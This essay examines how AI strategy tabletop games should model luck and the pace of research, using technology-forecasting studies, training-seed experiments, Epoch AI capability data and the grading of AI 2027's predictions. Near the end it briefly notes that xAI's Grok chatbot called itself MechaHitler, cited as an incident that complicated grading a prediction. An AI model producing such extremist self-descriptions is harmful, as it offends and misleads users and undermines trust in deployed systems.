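Farmer and Lafond tested their model by making 6,391 forecasts from past years. They estimated the pace from five yearly changes and forecast up to 20 years ahead. The squared errors grew with the forecasting distance much as the formula predicts, but were about twice as large. They could explain the extra error by assuming that part of each year's surprise carries over into the next. The best fit carried over 63 per cent, although an average of the technologies' own estimates gave only 25 per cent. Some of this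 carryover may be an artefact, because many of the costs are averages over a year, and averaging can itself link neighbouring years.

A designer who believes in the spillover can have the players roll two new dice each turn and count every die for two turns. Four dice still count each turn, so the average stays the same, but lucky and unlucky spells last longer and the variance over a whole game roughly doubles. The spillover might fit AI better than beer, since a new training method usually keeps helping for a while.

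The researchers also found that technologies that improve faster are less predictable. On average, K is about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement, both measured in logarithms of cost. A technology that improves as fast as the transistor did, at 0.50 a year, should therefore have surprises about 80 per cent as large as its average gain. The actual figure was 84 per cent for memory chips but 48 per cent for transistors. The AI index has a yearly spread of about 50 per cent, if one half-year's surprise is independent of the next. A designer who trusts the general pattern more than six data points about AI would roll only one or two dice per half-year instead of four.

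Combining several trends is unlikely to remove much of this luck. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts that extend costs over time with forecasts that extend them over cumulative production. In the vast majority of cases, both missed in the same direction by a similar amount. A designer who averages a compute trend with a time-horizon trend will probably see similar errors, because an event that makes one forecast wrong will often make the other wrong too.

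### How often does a technology jump?

Bell curves and dice pools make enormous gains almost impossible, but technologies do sometimes leap far ahead of their trends. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), an AI Impacts study of 37 trends, reports ten events that each clearly added more progress than another century of the old trend would have. Another five added between ten and a hundred years' worth.

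Nuclear weapons are the most dramatic example. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half as powerful as TNT by weight to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Grace notes that they relied on a newly discovered physical process, that the Manhattan Project spent far more than earlier research on explosives, and that a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material.

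Smooth progress can also produce a jump when it crosses a threshold. Early aeroplanes got steadily faster, but they couldn't cross the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. When two pilots did so in 1919, they travelled about four times as fast as the record-holding liner. Someone who followed both the range and the speed of aeroplanes could have predicted this. Similarly, if a game awards a capability level when effective compute passes a threshold, players experience a jump even though the underlying progress is smooth, so the designer doesn't need to add luck to make it dramatic.

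These cases are a poor basis for odds. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* found a large jump in 15 of 38 trends, and a large jump that clearly broke the trend in 32 per cent of the 38. But its researchers mostly chose technologies that looked likely to contain a jump, so AI Impacts (2015) suggests treating its counts as a "loose upper bound" on how common jumps are. *A prior for technological discontinuities* describes a separate count with 12 big jumps in 50 technologies, or 24 per cent.

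Both figures are the share of technologies that have ever jumped, but a designer needs the chance of a jump during a game. If each record covers about a century, 24 to 32 per cent works out to a chance of roughly 0.3 to 0.4 per cent a year, or 1 to 1.5 per cent in a four-year game. A century is only a guess, and the longest records cover thousands of years. Even so, a jump on this scale is too rare for an ordinary research die. A designer who wants to explore one should write it into the scenario and tell the players afterwards that it was unlikely.

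By this standard, o1 wasn't a jump. In December 2024 it was 8.4 points above Epoch AI's trend for ordinary language models, or about 1.4 years of progress at the old pace. The change of pace mattered more than the size of the gain. Grace sees the same pattern in the Egyptian pyramids, where the first big leap in height began a period of much faster growth. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration in AI to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models, so even in hindsight researchers can't place it within a single half-year turn.

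### What happens when a company trains the same model twice?

Some of the luck in AI research might come from training. Developers set a model's starting values at random and feed it text in a random order, so two runs with the same settings, data and computers produce different models. Researchers can measure how different they are by changing only the random seed, the number that determines the starting values and the order of the text.

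In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues compared fifty training runs, ten for each of five sizes of language model. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally consistent across the ten runs of each size. Only two runs were outliers, and both had sudden spikes in error during training. But models of the same size often answered individual questions differently, so two companies can reach the same capability level with models that are good at different things. A game can represent this by letting each company choose different products.

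More recent work supports the same conclusion. Three runs of one configuration in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 points across a range of tasks. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that the predictions of larger models trained with different seeds become more similar again late in training, while those of smaller models never do.

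However, *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) found surprisingly large differences between runs with the same setup. The paper tested whether models needed less ordinary text if they were first trained on artificial sequences. Some runs showed a gain and others a loss. The effect was small enough for the random seed to outweigh it, so the result may be better evidence of how hard modest improvements are to detect than of how much a company's finished model depends on chance.

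This suggests that a game's dice should mostly represent whether a new recipe works, rather than the random numbers inside a training run. A company that repeats a known recipe will probably get a similar model. If a designer wants a card for a failed training run, the two outliers in fifty suggest a chance of about 4 per cent. All fifty models were tiny by current standards, with at most 410 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and both outliers were among the ten largest. Van der Wal and colleagues also identified early signs of instability, which companies can watch for so that they can stop a bad run before it uses up its budget.

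### Luck that rivals share

The record of frontier progress doesn't show how much luck each company should have, or how much of that luck should come from shocks that affect all companies rather than just one. Epoch AI's data include models from every large developer, so three of them can be compared over the same half-years.

| Half-year | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2024 | 2.6 | 8.9 | 10.2 |
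| Second half of 2024 | 13.9 | 4.3 | 8.0 |
| First half of 2025 | 4.8 | 8.7 | 10.7 |
| Second half of 2025 | 7.6 | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| First half of 2026 | 6.6 | 12.5 | 1.6 |
| Total | 35.5 | 41.4 | 37.7 |

In a single half-year, one company's gain was sometimes several times another's, but over two and a half years the totals differ by less than 6 points. OpenAI's biggest gain came in late 2024 with its reasoning models. Within just over three months, the Chinese company DeepSeek, Anthropic and Google had released reasoning models too, and Google's scored higher than OpenAI's o1. The companies shared the same breakthrough but reached it at different times. A designer could copy this by letting one company roll for a breakthrough and giving its rivals a bonus on the next turn.

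Separate dice with no such link would let the companies drift apart. Suppose two companies each roll four dice a turn, and each success is worth 4.5 points. After five turns, the gap between them has a standard deviation of about 13.5 points, or about a year of progress at the recent pace. The gap between OpenAI and Anthropic was never more than 8.4 points at the end of any half-year in the table, and it was below one point at the end of the last.

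Separate dice also let a company overtake, by luck, a rival that has made better decisions. Suppose one laboratory assigns four researchers every turn and another assigns three. Both start level and count their successes on a progress track. After one turn, the smaller laboratory is ahead 25 per cent of the time. After eight turns, when the larger one has spent a third more for four years, the smaller one is still ahead in 18 per cent of games, and its players will probably credit their strategy for the lead.

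The simplest remedy is to roll some dice in public. Each turn, the facilitator rolls two dice that count for everybody. The larger laboratory then rolls two more of its own and the smaller one rolls one more. Each still has the same average and the same spread as before, but the smaller laboratory is ahead after eight turns in only 8 per cent of games. (A laboratory with a single researcher would count only the first public die.) In general, if two equal companies each have a standard deviation of K per turn, and r is the correlation between their results, the change in the gap between them has a variance of

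2K² × (1 − r)

Farmer and Lafond use the version with r = 0 to estimate when one technology will become cheaper than another. Setting r to 0 may be reasonable for solar panels and coal, but it seems less reasonable for AI companies, which read each other's papers and hire each other's staff.

The real race has had many lead changes too. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* counts 17 since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. That count includes every time a company replaced its own best model. In Epoch AI's September data, the lead passed from one company to another nine times between February 2024 and June 2026. So frequent lead changes alone don't make a game unrealistic. But the leading companies were close together and released models at different times, so whichever had released most recently often led. The index doesn't record spending, so it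 can't show how often a company got ahead despite investing less.

Private dice also make the frontier advance faster and more steadily than shared dice do. If four companies start a turn level and each rolls four dice of its own, the frontier advances by the best of the four results, which averages 2.3 successes with a relative spread of 33 per cent. If they all share the same four dice, the average is 1.3 successes and the spread is 71 per cent. A game with only private dice therefore has a steadier frontier and more erratic rivals than in the six half-years. To match both, the designer should make a good part of the luck shared, then lower the odds until the frontier's average pace is right.

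### When a group plays only once

Most groups play an AI strategy game only once, so luck has no chance to average out, and a few rolls can decide what they learn. Suppose two groups start from the same position with four dice a turn, and one signs a treaty that halves research. Over four turns, the group with the treaty will make at least as many advances as the other about one time in six. If the two groups then compared results, both might conclude that treaties do nothing.

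Removing luck altogether has drawbacks too. Players on a fixed schedule like the AI Futures Project's treat the dates as facts, and they never have to decide how much to spend on a project that might fail.

The table compares several options between these extremes. In each, the game lasts eight turns, the frontier gains a level every other turn on average, and players do nothing to change the pace.

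| Method | Average levels gained | Standard deviation | Games with three to five levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule, a level every second turn | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| Narrow band: a level every second turn, but one turn early on a 6 and one turn late on a 1 | 3.8 | 0.7 | 99% |
| Twelve cards, six of them successes, one drawn each turn without replacement | 4 | 0.9 | 94% |
| One six-sided die a turn, success on 4 or more | 4 | 1.4 | 71% |
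| Hidden pace: one card drawn at the start sets the winning number at 5, 4 or 3 for the whole game | 4 | 1.7 | 58% |

The narrow band gives players something to worry about without letting one roll dominate the session. It suits a class that has to reach a particular situation, such as the arrival of AGI, before the lesson ends, because a group that gets there a turn late can still discuss it. But it misleads players about the real uncertainty almost as much as a fixed schedule does, so the facilitator should say in the debrief that forecasters disagree by far more than one turn.

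Cards drawn without replacement correct bad luck as the game goes on. If the first five cards are all failures, six of the remaining seven are successes, so the next draw has an 86 per cent chance of success. The odds rise after each failure, as they do on a progress track, and no group can fail more than six times in a row. Observant players will count the cards, though. A player acting as a company's chief executive may then know that a breakthrough is almost certain next turn, which no real chief executive would know. Adding cards weakens both the correction and the advantage of counting. With 24 cards, 12 of them successes, the standard deviation rises to about 1.2 levels, close to that of a die. The facilitator could instead remove two cards unseen before play.

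A hidden pace produces the widest range of results, but players can adapt to it, unlike ordinary bad luck. A group with the slow card can infer from its few breakthroughs that AI is hard in this world and plan accordingly. After eight turns, though, players often can't be sure which card they had. Four successes are the most likely result with the middle card, but they also come up 17 per cent of the time with the slow card and 17 per cent with the fast one. The facilitator therefore has to reveal the card in the debrief.

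A hidden pace works well with a less random way of awarding levels, such as the narrow band or the deck. If the designer draws a card to set the pace, the variation between groups then mostly reflects uncertainty that forecasters really have. If several groups play in parallel, the facilitator should deal the pace cards without replacement instead of having each group draw its own. When three groups each draw independently from the same three cards, they get three different paces only 22 per cent of the time.

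### Measuring how much the dice decide

Designers can test how much luck their rules contain. Goodman, Perez-Liebana and Lucas (2025), in *Seeding for Success*, measured this for 15 tabletop games by fixing the random seed, which determines every shuffle and roll. They picked 200 seeds for each game and had equally skilled AI players play 1,000 times on each seed. If the shuffles and dice didn't matter, the first player's win rate would be about the same on every seed.

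The seed affected the results much more in some games than in others. With the most extreme 5 per cent of seeds left out, the first player's win rate varied by 6 percentage points in Connect 4, which contains no luck. It varied by 27 points in Dominion, a card game, by 51 in Catan, a board game about settling an island, and by 99 in a short version of poker, where some deals decided the game.

The researchers then fixed one source of luck at a time. In Catan, players build on a randomly arranged map and roll dice every turn to see which parts produce resources. With the map fixed, win rates varied by 31 points depending on which map was used. With only the dice rolls fixed, win rates varied by 11 points depending on the rolls. The dice probably matter less because there are many rolls and each one produces resources for everybody, like the public dice in the research example. The map comes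 from a single shuffle, and its effects last the whole game. An AI game's equivalents of the map are the starting budgets, the pace card and the first breakthrough, especially if that breakthrough brings more researchers. They deserve more testing than the die that players roll every turn.

Luck also mattered more when the players were better, because weak players often waste good cards that strong players would use to win. In an earlier study, the researchers found that the random seed seemed to make no difference in Catan, and they suspected that the AI players were too weak. They saw the 51-point range only after building better ones. A designer who tests a research rule with students or a simple computer program may therefore find that the dice hardly matter, and later see them decide a game between experienced officials.

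Some luck is worth keeping. The designer of Colt Express, a game about train robbers, gave the characters unequal abilities because he wanted each to feel different. The publisher of Theme Park, a game still in development, replaced some randomly dealt starting cards with more balanced fixed sets after seeing the results, but kept the other random deck because much of the fun came from it. An AI game can likewise keep the luck that adds something and remove the rest. Uneven luck between companies may be worth keeping if it creates front-runners for the players to bargain with, while a random starting budget may add nothing.

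An AI strategy game often has no winner, so the designer has to measure other outcomes, such as whether anybody reached AGI by the sixth turn or whether a treaty survived. Nobody can run a four-hour exercise 200,000 times with people, but a spreadsheet can simulate the research rules alone, with scripted spending. Language models could also stand in for the players, though less skilled stand-ins might hide some of luck's effect on the result.

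### Repeating a game with the same luck

Duplicate bridge removes some of the luck by having every table play the same deals, so pairs can compare how well they played identical cards. Several groups in an AI exercise can likewise use the same research rolls. The facilitator prepares a grid for each company, with a row for each turn and a column for each researcher, and writes a die roll in every box. A company that assigns three researchers uses the first three numbers in that turn's row.

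The treaty example shows the benefit of giving both groups the same grid. The group whose treaty halves its research uses only the first two of the four numbers in each row, so it can never make more advances than the other group. It ties over four turns only if the other group's eight extra dice all fail, which happens 4 per cent of the time. With separate dice, it does at least as well 17 per cent of the time. The grid also improves the debrief, because the facilitator can show a team what one more researcher would have achieved in the third turn.

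If all the rolls come from a single list, one extra attempt by one company changes every later result, and the groups no longer have the same luck. Goodman and colleagues avoided this by keeping the random numbers for the game separate from those for the players' decisions. A paper grid with a fixed box for each researcher also prevents the problem.

Playing each grid twice, with the companies swapping columns for the second game, also makes the results more precise, because the grid's unfairness cancels out. Suppose one grid lets a company win 80 per cent of the time and another favours its rival just as much. Pairing games this way then cuts the variance by 36 per cent compared with playing each game on a random grid, so 100 paired games are about as informative as 156 separate ones. The gain depends on how strongly luck decides the game. In a test with 1,000 games, pairing narrowed the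 margin of error from 6.2 to 3.5 percentage points for poker, but by less than one point for each of the other ten games compared.

Using human groups limits the method because people remember a grid they have already played. Different groups therefore have to play each grid, and they differ in experience and temperament. Referees who rule freely add variation that a grid does not remove. Each grid is also only one sample of luck. If four groups all play a grid in which the first breakthrough comes on turn two, their agreement shows only how people react to an early breakthrough. With eight groups, an analyst would do better to use four grids twice each than one grid eight times, and to include both early and late breakthroughs among the four.

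## Have the numbers in AI games been tested against events?

Repeating a game with the same luck shows how players react to an early or late breakthrough, but not how often breakthroughs should come. Learning that requires comparing the game's numbers with later events. The Intelligence Rising and *AI 2027* teams have each done this for their own work.

### A pace that was meant to be too fast

The designers of Intelligence Rising made AI advance faster in the game than their own median estimates, partly to keep the political world familiar. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they had "no intention of convincing participants" that the pace was accurate. Looking back in 2024, they found "to our chagrin" that the faster pace had been closer to events than they expected.

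The match is weak evidence that the odds are right, because four years is only two of the game's two-year rounds. If the world gained a level in both rounds, a rule with a 33 per cent chance per round would produce that record 11 per cent of the time, and a rule with a 90 per cent chance would produce it 81 per cent of the time. A perfect match would therefore count against very low odds but give little reason to choose one higher figure over another. The match is also hard to check, because the designers give no dated list of real systems that correspond to the levels in their technology tree.

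The three people who judged the match had also designed the game, run its sessions and written the paper, and they acknowledge that this can introduce bias. They had written reports for 17 of the 43 games, but those reports describe what happened in play. They also say that running the game gave them a more visceral sense of how fast AI was moving, which could easily have influenced what they saw as a match.

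The designers acknowledge that the game got some things wrong. It gives the main roles to giants such as Alphabet and Microsoft, but they think small start-ups led the development of the most innovative AI. Start-ups appear in the game only as outside shocks. If they had been teams with one or two units of talent each, the dice rule would have given them poor odds. The designers' rule for who makes breakthroughs therefore seems to have been less accurate than the overall pace of progress they built into the game.

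### Grading *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise bases its pace on *AI 2027*, which was closer to a best guess. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the scenario's timeline was similar to Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. He adds that they chose a detailed story because it is more useful than a vague one, though less likely to come true.

The project's method is to write a detailed scenario, wait, check whether events are roughly on track, and then estimate how fast they are moving compared with the scenario. A score of 1 means a trend is on pace, and 0.5 means it is moving half as fast. In the scenario, for example, the leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI's valuation was $300 billion when the scenario came out that April and reached $500 billion in October. The rise took six months instead of two, so its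 score is about a third.

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put overall progress at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. Some of the individual results were:

| Prediction for 2025 | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 85%, from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
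| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June | October |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The overall figure depends on how the project averages the results. Averaging by category gives 58 to 66 per cent, but averaging the 15 predictions individually gives a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent. The project prefers averaging by category because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which had mostly grown on schedule. That argument is reasonable, but the project made it after the results were in.

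The scores also depend on the baseline. METR's 80 per cent time horizon for coding grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central forecast from the project's April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the project originally published, which contained an error. The project also scored AI's speed-up of software research very low. In a discussion on Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's writers explained that this was mostly because the team had lowered its estimate of how large the speed-up had been, which can't be read off a public chart, rather than its estimate of how fast it was growing.

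In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70 to 90 per cent and used 75 per cent as its working figure. The project had dropped its old predictions about benchmarks, which had gone badly, and about computing power, which had gone well, and had split the research speed-up into public and internal figures, so the rise from 65 per cent doesn't show that AI sped up. It also judged the scenario's account of mid-2026 to be "more of a miss", because China had not merged its AI projects or heavily prioritised chips, both of which happen in the scenario.

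A designer can turn these grades into odds by multiplying the hazard rate by the pace. If the scenario implied a 56 per cent chance of gaining a level each turn, the chance would fall to 46 per cent at 75 per cent of the scenario's pace, and to 41 per cent at 65 per cent of it. The tabletop exercise's opening date would move from April 2027 to December 2027 at the higher pace, or to May 2028 at the lower one, if the pace stayed constant. The project expects computing power and staff to grow more slowly, which would push the dates back further.

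But the graded predictions stop in mid-2026, before the exercise begins. In the scenario, going from superhuman coding to superintelligence takes most of a year. In the first grading, Kokotajlo's median for a similar stretch was about one year and Lifland's was about two. If Lifland is right, the part of the timetable that players experience is about twice as fast as it should be, and no one could tell that from a good grade for the 2025 predictions.

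### A likelihood test

The dice rules can be tested against the Epoch Capabilities Index. A game designer could define a capability level as 5 points on the index and a turn as half a year. The frontier stood at 126.2 points in mid-2023, so the levels would be at 131.2, 136.2, 141.2 and so on. By mid-2026 the frontier had reached 162.5. It passed at least one new level in four of the six half-years, all except late 2023 and early 2024.

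If the chance of a level is p in every turn, and the turns are independent, the probability of this exact record is

p^4 × (1 − p)^2

A rule's likelihood is the probability it gives to what actually happened. The test compares success chances of 33, 56 and 90 per cent. In the dice pool from Intelligence Rising, the first is the chance for one researcher, the second is the chance for two, and the third is close to the chance for six. The likelihoods are 0.0055, 0.0188 and 0.0066 respectively.

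The middle rule fits the record best, but only about three times as well as either of the others. Someone who thought the three rules equally plausible beforehand should now give them probabilities of 18, 61 and 21 per cent. The best-fitting chance is 67 per cent, but every chance between 37 and 89 per cent fits at least a third as well, so a designer could use this record to defend almost any rule in that range.

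Even this result depends on how the designer counts. The frontier gained 4.8 points in early 2025, which crosses a line only because earlier progress carries over. If each half-year had to gain 5 points on its own, only three half-years would succeed. Five would succeed if the lines fell on round numbers such as 130 and 135, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 130.0 just reaches the first line.

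| Chance per half-year | Three of six | Four of six | Five of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 0.0110 | 0.0055 | 0.0027 |
| 56% | 0.0151 | 0.0188 | 0.0235 |
| 90% | 0.0007 | 0.0066 | 0.0590 |

The 90 per cent rule performs very badly in one column and clearly best in another. That difference depends on fractions of a point, while Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for o1 alone runs from 140.9 to 143.7. Epoch AI's later revisions can also move an old model across a line.

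The test counts late 2023 as a failed roll, although rival companies were probably training the models that overtook GPT-4 a few months later.

If the true chance is 56 per cent, it would take about 29 half-years on average for the record to favour it over 33 per cent by twenty to one. Older data don't help much. Epoch AI has extended the index back to December 2021 but warns that scores from before 2023 are highly uncertain. The frontier also sped up in 2024, so a single constant chance may be the wrong model for the whole record.

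### Getting more out of the evidence

The yes-or-no test ignores the size of each gain. The frontier crossed three lines in late 2024, one in each half of 2025 and two in early 2026, for a total of seven. If a game lets the frontier gain several levels in a turn, the designer can use this count. Let λ be the hazard rate, which is then also the average number of levels per turn. The likelihood is proportional to

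λ^7 × exp(−6λ)

Chances of 33, 56 and 90 per cent correspond to hazard rates of 0.41, 0.81 and 2.30. The middle rule is now 11 times as likely as the slowest and five times as likely as the fastest.

Finer levels would sharpen the test only with a more precise measure, or with several whose errors differ. With levels of 2.5 points, the frontier crossed 14 lines, and the same calculation makes the middle rule 126 times likelier than the slowest. But the calculation treats the luck in each step as independent, and one change in training methods carried the frontier across five of those lines in late 2024. The steps are also about as small as the errors in the scores. A designer could run the test on three measures that Epoch AI has compared: its own index, METR's time horizons and a combined mathematics score.

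Testing OpenAI, Anthropic and Google separately gives more results, 15 half-years in all from January 2024 to June 2026. If the lines start from each company's own score at the end of 2023, a company crossed at least one line in 13 of the 15. If each half-year is treated as an independent roll, these results are 27 times as likely under the 90 per cent rule as under the 56 per cent rule. But the companies shared methods, so their results weren't independent. If they had always moved together, there would be only five results, and four successes out of five are only about one and a half times as likely under the 90 per cent rule. The right ratio lies somewhere in between and depends on how much luck the companies share.

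None of this tests what extra spending buys, which players care about most. Suppose that one company has a 33 per cent chance per turn and another spends twice as much. A dice pool gives the bigger spender a 56 per cent chance, while the exponent of 0.3 from the solar elicitations gives it 39 per cent. Telling these apart at odds of twenty to one would take about 56 half-years of the bigger company's results, even if everyone knew the smaller company's odds exactly. Records from many companies would shorten the wait, but they would have to include what each company spent. The training compute column in Epoch AI's table of models by country is blank for GPT-5.2. The AI Futures Project doubted that anyone had done a much larger training run than GPT-4.5's in 2025, but couldn't rule it out.

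### Publishing the odds first

The designer in this example chose the size of a level, the starting line and the three rules after seeing the scores, which makes it easy to pick a test that a favourite rule will pass. For a fair test, the designer would have to publish the index, the lines and the odds before the turn begins, along with an explanation of how the game will treat any score that Epoch AI later revises.

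State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026) shows how forecasts can be tested against events. The annual report makes predictions that readers can check within about a year, never edits the wording afterwards, and grades each one as a hit, a partial or a miss, with a reason. In 2026 it graded ten predictions from the year before as two hits, five partials and three misses. Its own staff do the grading and advise readers to treat the partials with suspicion. A game can avoid partials by stating odds for events that either happen or don't. After each half-year, the designer multiplies the rule's running likelihood by the probability the rule gave to what happened, and anyone can repeat the calculation.

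Loose wording has made some predictions in *AI 2027* hard to grade. The scenario predicted that by late 2025 AI systems in ordinary use would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. Then xAI's chatbot Grok began calling itself MechaHitler. The prediction excluded behaviour that users had prompted, and this episode was only partly prompted, so the project left the question open. A reader also asked how the project could grade the leading company's advantage without naming the company.

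Designers should also register more than one measure. According to the AI Futures Project, respondents to a survey of forecasts for 2025 predicted a score of 88 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, but the actual score was 81. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half. A game built on these forecasts would look too fast if tested only on the benchmark and too slow if tested only on revenue.

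Short-term results can still be evidence about a designer's later numbers. Epoch AI found that survey respondents who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict faster progress on benchmarks. But some people expect human-level AI to take a long time because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to it, so a good record of predicting benchmark results would not confirm their odds for the last level in a game.

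### Would the findings survive different odds?

Designers can run a sensitivity test, changing a number to see whether the game's conclusions change, without waiting for events. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report no games played with different research odds. They mention a separate study, based on surveys and interviews, of how the game influences players. Epstein's experiment with AI judges, which changed only who set the odds, is closer to a sensitivity test, but its game was about a cyberattack, not the pace of research. The experiments that Avin and colleagues cite in support of role-play are about predicting people's decisions, not how often research succeeds.

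A rough sensitivity test of the simultaneous finishes in Intelligence Rising needs no players. Suppose two companies race for one level with separate dice and an equal chance p per turn. They finish on the same turn with a probability of

p / (2 − p)

The chance of a tie is 20 per cent when the chance of research success is 33 per cent, 38 when it is 56, and 82 when it is 90. These three rules score almost the same on the index, yet ties are uncommon under the first and usual under the third. Before drawing lessons about a world with several advanced AIs, the game's designers could run a few sessions at each setting and see how often the teams still tie.
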